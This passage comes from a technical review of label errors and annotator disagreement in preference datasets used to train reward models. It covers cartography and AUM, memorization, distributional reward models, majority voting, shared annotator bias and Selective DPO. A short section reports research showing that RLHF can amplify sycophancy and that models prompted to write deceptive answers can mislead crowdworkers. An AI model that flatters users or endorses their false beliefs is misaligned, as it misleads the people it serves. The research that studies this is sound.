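In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for five epochs on three datasets and averaged each pair's reward gap over every epoch but the first. This average is the pairwise version of AUM. For most pairs, the gap stayed close to zero and changed little between epochs, whereas in classification most examples were easy to learn. This result also seems to differ from the map by Zhang and colleagues, in which most pairs had low loss, perhaps because the datasets differed.

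In the overwhelming majority of pairs with strongly negative averages, the model scored the longer response much higher, but the label favored the shorter one. A developer who inspected the pairs with the lowest AUM would therefore mostly see pairs where the shorter response was chosen. Some of those labels may be wrong, but many could come from people who wanted a short answer, as in the tea pair.

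Singhal and colleagues also trained new reward models on only the low-confidence examples, roughly half of each dataset. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 58.8% on WebGPT, from 70% to 59.5% on Stack and from 80% to 77.2% on RLCD. They did not report results for a random half, so some of the drop may come from having less data.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* plots the quality of the responses to a prompt and how much that quality varies. Its name resembles cartography more than any other study's, but it does not use training dynamics.

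Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to second-split forgetting in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one objective and then on another, and tracked held-out pairs for both. On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness after helpfulness cut the share of helpfulness pairs with positive margins from 66.1% to 55.4%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness stayed at about 96% after training for helpfulness. They did not plant any label errors, and the two stages had different goals, so the losses on HH-RLHF are weak evidence of which labels were wrong. But they do show that a model can forget correctly labeled pairs when the second stage trains for a different goal. To detect errors, a developer should split the data at random so that both halves contain the same mixture of goals.

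### What reward models memorize

These methods treat an example that a model has to memorize as a likely exception or error. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization in reward models directly. For each pair, they calculated

memorization = P(recorded choice, pair in training) − P(recorded choice, pair held out)

where P is the average probability that a reward model gives to the recorded choice. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of the data. Each pair was in the training data for 20 copies and absent for the other five. The pairs came from PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets in which users rated or chose responses in their own conversations.

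The reward models had to memorize many pairs that violated a simple rule, such as those with a very short chosen response. They also had to memorize refusals, though they predicted compliant responses easily. These pairs aren't necessarily mislabeled, since a refusal or a one-word answer can be the better response. Politically charged pairs, where users might prefer different responses, tended to have medium probabilities whether or not the models trained on them. This hints that contested pairs may look different from exceptions, though Verhoeven and colleagues call that part of their analysis tentative.

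Memorization was also high for pairs in which the user strongly preferred one response. These should be the easiest pairs to judge, but the models gained much more from training on them than from training on similar pairs. The training loss for PRISM used the strength of each user's preference, which may explain part of the effect there. A similar pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not use preference strength.

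So a high memorization score doesn't show that a label is wrong. If a reward model gives the multiplication pair's label a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.1 when the pair is held out, the pair's score is 0.8. The wing pair could have the same two probabilities, and therefore the same score.

### Training for a single epoch

Cartography and AUM average over many epochs, but developers often train reward models for only one. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data" and attributes it to memorization. Cohere instead trained its reward model in two stages on different data, first about 4 million lower-quality pairs relabeled by other reward models, then about 350,000 high-quality ones.

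Other teams saw milder effects. Verhoeven and colleagues found that held-out accuracy peaked after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. Singhal and colleagues found no significant drop after five epochs.

When training lasts a single epoch, a developer can score all the pairs at several checkpoints. For HH-RLHF, ten checkpoints would require about 1.6 million pair scores. But at most checkpoints the model has trained on the earlier pairs and not the later ones, so each pair's average score partly depends on the order of the data. Using only the checkpoints from before the model trains on a pair removes that effect, but leaves almost no scores for pairs near the start. Several runs with the data in different orders would help, but would take more compute.

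Second-split forgetting is harder to adapt, because a model can't forget a label it never learned. A developer could train a separate copy for several epochs, use it to find suspicious pairs, then discard it. But the method depends on updates from the second half carrying over to related pairs, and they may no longer do so if the copy collapses in the way Cohere describes.

Models do not always learn correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with some wrong answers, using the entire dataset for every update. The networks fitted the wrong answers before the correct ones, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong. This probably happened because each wrong answer had a larger effect on the update than each correct one. Preference training normally uses small batches, so this order may not appear there. If it does,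 it would mislead any method that treats early learning as a sign of a correct label.

### Pretrained models and labels without classes

Most of the image networks above started from random weights, so which examples were hard for them depended mainly on the other training data. In a language model, pretraining already gives the popular explanation in the wing pair an advantage, and a few updates may only just outweigh it. The resulting small positive margin could disappear quickly in the second half even though the label is right. BERT's results on sentiment don't rule this out, because pretraining usually helps a model classify "lacks depth" as negative.

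The other difference is that the label "chosen" does not describe what a response contains. Every image labeled "bird" teaches a network something about birds, but a pair about green tea teaches a model almost nothing about whether 408 or 418 is correct. The effect of a wrong label depends on whether the data contains other pairs that test the same distinction. The multiplication pair has such neighbors if the data includes many arithmetic pairs and the model learns a general rule from them. A pair that rewards the wrong birth year for an obscure composer probably has none, so the model may keep the error as long as it would keep a rare but correct fact. Maini and colleagues did not test this case in their synthetic experiment, where every mislabeled example came from a common group.

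A random split puts label errors with a shared cause, such as a bias toward longer responses, in both halves of the data. Training on the second half therefore reinforces these errors, and the model is more likely to forget the correctly labeled pairs in which the shorter response won.

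## When annotators disagree, is one of them wrong?

One of them is sometimes wrong, but researchers who examined two preference datasets found that most disagreements came at least partly from taste or from different readings of the prompt. The votes alone don't show the cause. If annotators split 3–2, two of them may have misread the pair, or careful annotators may simply disagree about it.

### Why annotators disagree

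Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, the disagreement was strong, meaning that at least one annotator on each side thought their preferred response was significantly better.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to test the list.

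| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | What the user is asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
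| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a false or garbled response matters, or whether it is false | 14% | 24% |

Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The shares for the different causes add up to about 160% for each dataset because a disagreement can have several causes.

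The last row counts errors in the responses, not errors by annotators. An annotator who misses a false claim has made a mistake, but if two annotators both notice the claim and only one considers it minor, neither is wrong. Multiplying the figures suggests that such disagreements affect roughly 6% of all pairs in each dataset. Annotators can also misclick or misread any pair, and nobody can detect that just by reading the pair afterwards.

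These percentages are rough. Even with a sample of 100 pairs, a measured share of 24% is compatible with a true share between 17% and 33%. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (chance-corrected agreement was about 0.58). They also had to infer the causes from the text because they couldn't ask the annotators.

### Why reward models hide disagreement

Developers usually take the majority vote, so a pair with a 3–2 vote gets the same label and the same weight in training as one with a 5–0 vote.

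Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 ratings combined in a similar way. When people agreed on the better response, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. The gap was nearly as large, at 1.34 points, when people strongly favored different responses. It was 0.86 points when they agreed the responses were tied.

Training on every individual vote made the reward gaps smaller but didn't make contested pairs easier to find. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the previous section) to test how well a small reward gap identifies contested pairs. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. This may be because contested responses often look very different, like the 356-word and 53-word answers about necklaces. A model that gives each response a single score may turn that difference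 into a large gap.

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead. In one version, the score of each response follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores of responses A and B then has

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the curves to match how the annotators' votes were divided among these categories.

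This lets the model distinguish a tie from a contested pair, which the Bradley–Terry formula can't do. Suppose the mean difference is zero for both. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call the pair a tie and 45% will strongly prefer one response or the other. The tea pair, with its short and long answers, should look like the second case.

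On MultiPref, this model raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5 raised it from 0.49 to 0.65. Accuracy in predicting the preferred response changed little on either dataset. But an AUROC of 0.65 means that the model still ranks an agreed pair as more contested than a contested pair about a third of the time. That is good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, but not for deciding that a particular pair is contested.

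The verdicts of AI judges also hide disagreement among annotators. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed, so a clear verdict from such a judge is weak evidence that people agree.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separated errors from legitimate differences by asking annotators to explain their labels and later judge the explanations. The task was natural language inference, in which people decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. The 500 items came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The procedure had three steps:

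1. Four annotators labeled every item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give an item more than one label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.
3. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

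In one item, the text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the statement says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. Two others pointed out that the text gives only the lowest price. In the second round, the first annotator rejected their own explanation, so "contradiction" counted as an error, even though two of the other three annotators had accepted the explanation.

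Of the 878 distinct labels the items received, 129 (15%) were errors. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that the annotators who wrote them had rejected, and to 0.69 when they kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. Much of the disagreement remained, though, and items still had 1.5 labels on average after annotators checked their own explanations. At most about a third of the labels beyond one per item were errors.

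Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well different methods ranked the errors at the top of a list. Average precision summarizes this, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% |
| Low confidence during training, as in dataset cartography | 22.8% |
| GPT-4, given the explanations | 31.3% |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5% |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8% |
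| Other annotators' judgments of the explanations | 46.5% |
| Votes of the four annotators, with confidence as a tiebreaker | 50.4% |

Confidence did poorly alone but gave the best result when used to break voting ties between labels, so votes and training dynamics contain different information. The four annotators had an advantage over the crowdworkers because their own second-round judgments defined what counted as an error. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones might do better. *EVADE*, a 2025 follow-up, uses language models to write and check the explanations.

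The method can only find errors that annotators recognize. In the wing pair, someone who believes the popular but wrong explanation would probably endorse it again a month later. The method can also count a legitimate opinion as an error if someone abandons it after reading a colleague's persuasive argument.

### Reasons and repeated judgments for preference pairs

No published study appears to have applied this whole procedure to preference pairs. The closest match is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which three to five people compared each pair and explained their preference in writing. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also wrote justifications, typically of 10 to 50 words. Neither project appears to have asked annotators to judge these justifications later.

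Annotators would probably change many of their votes if they judged the same pairs again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people did so after three days. They chose the same response 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

Some annotators who disagree may have had no settled preference, which is neither an error nor a real disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 and had formed one on the spot in 14. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because they were selected for their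 inconsistency. But if a pair divides people only because they answer arbitrarily, it should be treated as a tie, since neither side cares about the outcome.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also shift the results in one direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points higher. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

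Annotators' reasons can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps, and many justified a choice they had never made. An annotator who stands by a reason may be defending a preference that was never firm. Withdrawing a reason after seeing a specific mistake is stronger evidence, particularly when others can check the mistake. In the multiplication pair, an annotator who chose 418 as the product of 17 and 24 can work it out again and get 408.

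### What more votes can fix

If annotators make independent mistakes, more votes help. Let a be the probability that one annotator picks the better response. The majority is then right with probability

three annotators: a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

five annotators: a⁵ + 5a⁴(1 − a) + 10a³(1 − a)²

| One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
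| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

If annotators are 80% accurate, labeling 1,000 pairs once each produces about 200 errors. Taking the majority of three labels per pair reduces that to about 104, and the majority of five to about 58. Extra labels help much less when annotators are barely better than chance, as they may be on close pairs.

The size of the majority matters too. With three annotators at 80% accuracy, a unanimous vote is right 98.5% of the time. A 2–1 vote is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single label, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. About 48% of pairs would split 2–1. A developer who keeps only the majority label can no longer tell which labels are this weak.

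Repeated votes also let us estimate how reliable annotators are, which single labels don't allow without further assumptions. But the calculation assumes that each pair has a better response. If people are evenly split between the two answers in the tea pair, a larger panel will show the split more precisely, but its majority will still be arbitrary.

### When annotators share a bias

Collecting more votes doesn't remove an error that most annotators make. Suppose annotators are 90% accurate on four fifths of the pairs but only 40% accurate on the rest, where the worse response is more confident or flattering. Their average accuracy is still 80%.

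| Number of annotators | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% |
| 5 | 94% | 86% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

When annotators share a bias, adding votes raises accuracy at first by correcting mistakes on the ordinary pairs. Accuracy then falls back to 80%, because a large enough panel gets almost every biased pair wrong. Unanimous votes of three are also wrong more often, 7% of the time compared with 1.5% when errors are independent.

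A preference for confident answers can have this effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer cautiously, normally or assertively. Four crowdworkers checked each answer for factual errors, and the researchers took the most common verdict. They also checked a smaller sample themselves.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
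|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest, even when four of the crowdworkers' verdicts were combined. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased, but a difference of more than tenfold is hard to explain that way.

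People can also fall for flattering or agreeable answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), five crowdworkers compared a response that corrected a user's misconception with one that argued for it, for each of 266 misconceptions, without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The test was severe because the researchers had told a model to write deceptive answers and picked the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

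The preference for agreeable responses is weaker in ordinary preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this was appropriate because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the bias depends on who votes and how the task is set up.

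Training can greatly amplify a slight bias in annotators' preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that mild optimization makes a model endorse false beliefs more often if endorsing them earns a higher average reward than correcting them. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with a false claim. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Perfect training with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so a model that agreed with the claim 20% of the time before training would agree about 65% of the time afterward.

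Majority voting amplifies annotators' bias toward agreeable answers. If 55% of individual annotators favor the agreeable answer, the majority will favor it in 59% of five-person panels. Training on those majority labels would raise the model's rate of agreement to about 92%.

### Dropping pairs with low agreement

Wang and colleagues deal with disagreement by removing it. Their annotators rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), without an option for a tie. If both responses are too poor to compare, annotators can reject the pair. The researchers then do the following:

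1. Keep the three most similar ratings and ignore any others.
2. Drop the pair if those three ratings span more than two points. This removes 10% of pairs.
3. Average the three ratings and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Drop the pair if the result is zero, as it is for ratings of −1, −1 and +1. Results of zero make up 22% of pairs.

This leaves 7,118 pairs. Chance-corrected agreement rises from 0.489 to 0.843 after the second step and to 0.878 at the end. Most of that rise is probably automatic, since discarding dissenting ratings raises agreement whether or not the dissenters were wrong.

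The procedure can also keep a contested pair and make it look clear. If four people give ratings of −2, +1, +1 and +2, the three most similar are the positive ones. Their average rounds to +1, so the pair stays in the dataset and the strong dissent disappears. The procedure also doesn't remove errors that all the annotators share.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the filtered data, and it scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard in October 2024. A model trained on filtered data can therefore do well on pairs with an accepted answer. But a benchmark made of such pairs can't test whether the model represents both sides of a contested pair.

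### How to weight a pair when annotators disagree

A developer with several votes can train on their proportions instead of a single winner. If a share q of annotators prefers response A, the loss becomes

−q × log sigmoid(margin) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(−margin)

where the margin is positive when the model favors A. This is called a soft target. The strength of the push toward A is q − sigmoid(margin), so at a margin of zero a 3–2 vote gives a push of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary label. The push stops when the margin reaches log(q/(1 − q)), which is 0.41 for a 3–2 vote and 1.39 for a 4–1 vote. With an evenly divided vote there is no initial push at all.

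Five votes give only a rough estimate of q. After a 3–2 vote for A, the share of the wider population that prefers A could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%. A distributional reward model can reduce this uncertainty by learning from similar pairs, and it can estimate disagreement even for pairs with only one label. It can also separate contested pairs from ties, while soft targets and the "tied" category in Cho and colleagues' method do not distinguish between them.

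Strength of preference also helps in training. Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the chosen response was slightly better, better or much better. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. Giving slight preferences less weight makes sense because people tend to reverse them.

Correcting a label requires evidence of an error, and a minority vote isn't enough. Suppose the multiplication pair splits 3–2 in favor of 408, and the two dissenters withdraw their votes after checking the arithmetic. The developer can then treat 408 as the unanimous choice. If both sides of the tea pair stand by their reasons, the split should remain in the data. In the wing pair, a majority may confidently defend the wrong explanation, and a soft target would then train the model toward it. The developer then has to check the explanation against the physics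 instead of relying on the annotators' votes or confidence.

Developers could save money by asking annotators for reasons only when their votes differ, which would be about 2,900 pairs in HelpSteer2. In the second round of VariErr, four people each spent about 15 hours on 500 items. At that pace, judging the reasons for the HelpSteer2 pairs would take around 350 hours in total. The real figure would be higher because preference pairs are usually much longer than inference items.

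## When model and label conflict, which has turned out to be wrong?

In HH-RLHF, most labels that conflict very strongly with reward models' scores seem to be wrong. Among all the labels that conflict with a model's scores, however, correct ones probably outnumber wrong ones. This largely explains why reversing the conflicting labels improved training in one study but not in another.

### Ten reward models and GPT-4

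In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different random order. For each pair, they averaged the ten reward gaps (chosen minus rejected). The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

They then sorted held-out pairs by average gap, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 label them again.

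| Group of 500 held-out pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the label |
|---|---|
| Most negative average gap | 16.4% |
| Average gap near zero | 54.4% |
| Most positive average gap | 95.6% |

Most labels in the first group are probably wrong. For most of them to be right, GPT-4 would have to be wrong on more than a third of those pairs, which would require a strong bias shared by GPT-4 and the reward models. But the group makes up only about 3% of the held-out pairs.

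In the group near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the label about half the time, as we would expect from ties. In one such pair, with an average gap of 0.0027, a user wants help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

Wang and colleagues also divided the training pairs into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths improved accuracy. In another test, they treated the lowest tenth as mostly mislabeled. Reversing those labels made them less harmful, and so did softening them by training toward a probability below 1 for the recorded choice.

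These training results are weaker evidence of mislabeling than GPT-4's judgments, because they would also appear if the labels in the lowest tenths came from careful annotators with unusual tastes. Those tenths contain the pairs whose labels go against patterns in the rest of the dataset. In either case, a model trained only on those pairs learns the opposite patterns, so it does badly on held-out pairs that follow the usual ones, and reversing the labels fixes that.

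The measured benefit of reversing labels also depended on which labels were used for testing. The ordinary reward model did better than the models trained on reversed or softened labels when tested on the original held-out labels, but worse when tested on GPT-4's labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model had overfitted to noise, which is reasonable if GPT-4's labels are more accurate. In a separate check on the final language models' responses, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 91% of the time and the judges agreed with each other 93% of the time, but those comparisons may have been easier than the disputed pairs.

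### How many contradicted labels are wrong?

The share of wrong labels should be lower among all contradicted pairs than in the most negative 3%. Song and colleagues provide figures for a rough estimate. To find suspicious labels in HH-RLHF, they showed a language model a similar labeled pair for each pair they audited, and measured how much this changed the probability the model gave to the audited label. They flagged pairs with extreme average changes and passed them to an AI arbitrator, which faulted 31.5% of the flagged test pairs, compared with 18.4% of random ones.

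Language models that had gone through alignment training disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, and on about 37% of all test pairs. If 18.4% of the test labels are wrong and the models contradict 73% to 83% of them, these cases make up 13% to 15% of the test set, and 36% to 41% of all the labels that the models contradict.

When a model is still in training, a smaller share of the labels it conflicts with are wrong. During DPO, the ranking from the model's implicit reward matched the label for 41% of the confirmed contradictions and 71% of clean pairs. If 14.9% of training labels are wrong, as the arbitrator's check of random pairs suggests, about 26% of the labels that conflict with this model's ranking are wrong.

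Both estimates depend on the confirmed errors being typical of all errors. The confirmed errors are probably easier to spot than most, which would make the true shares lower, but the shares would be higher if the arbitrator missed many errors. Arbitrators from different companies often disagreed, so neither estimate is precise. Still, both are well below 50%, the share at which reversing every contradicted label would correct as many labels as it corrupted.

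One result, however, seems to favor the model over the labels. In a test described in *RLTHF*, researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, reversed every label it contradicted, and then ran DPO. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate against the starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The paper concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they corrupted.

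A higher win rate after reversing every label that the reward model contradicts doesn't prove that those labels were wrong, though they may have been. Reversing them makes the dataset consistent with patterns the reward model has already learned, so DPO has fewer conflicting examples to fit. If the judge that decides the wins also favors those patterns, the win rate can rise even if many of the labels were right before they were reversed.

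Careful human checks of preference pairs where the model contradicts the label would settle much of this, but they are scarce. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes one. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to predict which response people had preferred. They then inspected the probes' most confident errors by hand and found "no consistent pattern". They don't report how many labels were wrong, but if most had been plainly reversed, that would presumably have counted as a pattern. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probes' errors clustered on pairs with responses of similar length, which the paper describes as the most subjective.

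Models and labels may conflict less often where flaws are easier to see. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separate reward model to check several datasets. The model often gave the rejected response a higher score in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, but did so less often in a dataset of code. The paper suggests that missing features and syntax errors make the better response easier for both people and models to identify.

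### Selective DPO

The main evidence that the model is often wrong comes from Gao and colleagues, whose *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* measures a pair's difficulty by its held-out loss and by how late a model learns it. They first tested whether difficulty is consistent across training runs. They trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of UltraFeedback and recorded when each of the 40 runs learned each of 300 test pairs. The pairs were learned in much the same order across runs and models.

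A stable order doesn't show that the late pairs are correctly labeled, because a clear pair with a reversed label would also come late in every run.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether difficult pairs help or hurt. They trained four models on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset. Some runs used all the pairs in random order, some used all of them from easy to hard, and some used only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. Performance fell once training reached the hardest pairs. Most of the improvement came from leaving those pairs out, regardless of how the rest were ordered.

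Based on this, they propose Selective DPO, which ranks the pairs by held-out loss, keeps those with the lowest loss, and trains on them from easy to hard.

For UltraFeedback, they kept half of the pairs. The table compares the results with ordinary DPO and with two methods for handling wrong labels. One reverses labels that a separate reward model contradicts, and the other softens every label to a probability of 0.6. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers a model's response to one from a version of GPT-4. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

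| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, reversed labels | 13.1% | 15.4% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B, softened labels | 12.7% | 15.2% | 10.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, reversed labels | 15.9% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
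| Llama 3 8B, softened labels | 14.8% | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

Selective DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 10 to 16 points, while reversing contradicted labels raised it by less than one point. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses, which may explain why its gains are smaller when win rates are adjusted for length.

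The gains came with lower math scores. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Mistral scored 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. The other three models lost between 1 and 6 points. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to the filter removing difficult pairs, which often involve math, and to the model often writing correct answers in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. If the added pairs had been mostly mislabeled, we wouldn't expect them to help this much.

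Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. To test this, they trained each of three Qwen 2.5 models ten times on Argilla-7k, adding pairs from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to the win rates to find the best stopping point. It was 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion.

Some pairs hurt the 3B model but not the 14B model, which is the best evidence in the study that many difficult pairs have correct labels. A reversed label should mislead a large model as well as a small one, so these pairs were probably hard for the smaller model rather than mislabeled. Larger models may also tolerate wrong labels better, and Gao and colleagues did not plant wrong labels to rule this out.

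### The flip test

Gao and colleagues also tested whether label errors caused the drop in performance. They sorted Argilla-7k by held-out loss, reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and trained Mistral 7B on the result. Performance still fell, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause.

The test rules out that nearly all the labels in the hardest 40% were wrong, because reversing them would then have produced a nearly clean dataset. It can't show that few of them were wrong. If half were wrong, half would still be wrong after the reversal, and a mixed set like that does harm with either labeling. A set of ties or contested pairs might also do harm either way, since neither labeling is correct.

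A set of hard pairs can also be mostly labeled correctly even when its hardest pairs are mostly mislabeled. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and 80% of the labels are wrong among the hardest 100 and 15% are wrong among the next 300. Then 125 of the hardest 400 pairs are mislabeled, or about 31%.

| Treatment of the hardest 400 pairs | Wrong labels left | Correct labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 125 | 275 |
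| Reverse all 400 | 275 | 125 |
| Reverse only the hardest 100 | 65 | 335 |
| Drop all 400 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing all 400 labels more than doubles the errors, as the flip test would suggest. Reversing only the hardest 100 nearly halves the original number of errors, consistent with Wang and colleagues' results. Dropping all 400 removes every error but also removes 275 correct labels, some of which a larger model could have learned from. Selective DPO's benchmark gains are therefore compatible with any mixture of mislabeled and hard pairs.

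The nine example pairs that Gao and colleagues printed from Argilla-7k are consistent with this. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected responses are full of baby talk and giggling. The three pairs near the 60th percentile of loss, where performance began to decline, are correctly labeled but difficult. One asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another asks for a translation from Japanese to Filipino.

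The three pairs with the highest loss are different. One prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen one goes on to describe the scenery at length. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question. The rejected response is "Yes." and the chosen one is an excited ramble about passports. Gao and colleagues judge both pairs to be mislabeled, and write that the most difficult examples are "likely mislabeled", unusual in style or conceptually complex. Three pairs are too few to establish a rate, but they show how the two studies can both be right.

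The studies also used different data. Wang and colleagues worked with HH-RLHF, which has many label errors. The flip test used only one model and the cleaner of Gao and colleagues' two datasets. UltraFeedback would have been a better place to look for an effect of label noise, because difficult pairs did more damage there and it is known to contain mislabeled pairs.

### Where models' priors are wrong

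In the wing pair, the model's prior favors a popular but wrong explanation. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with misconceptions, can measure how common this is. Gao and colleagues report TruthfulQA scores before and after preference training on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Before preference training | After DPO | After Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.1 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
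| Llama 3 8B | 45.3 | 53.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.0 | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.7 | 60.9 | 63.8 |

DPO raised every score by 5 to 10 points. The preference labels evidently pushed the models away from some false answers they had favored, though a general shift toward cautious answers could explain part of the gain. Training on only the easiest half gave a lower score than DPO for three of the four models. When Mistral trained on the easiest 60%, its score rose from 52.0 to 57.2. So the harder pairs this added may have corrected misconceptions, though the evidence comes from one model.

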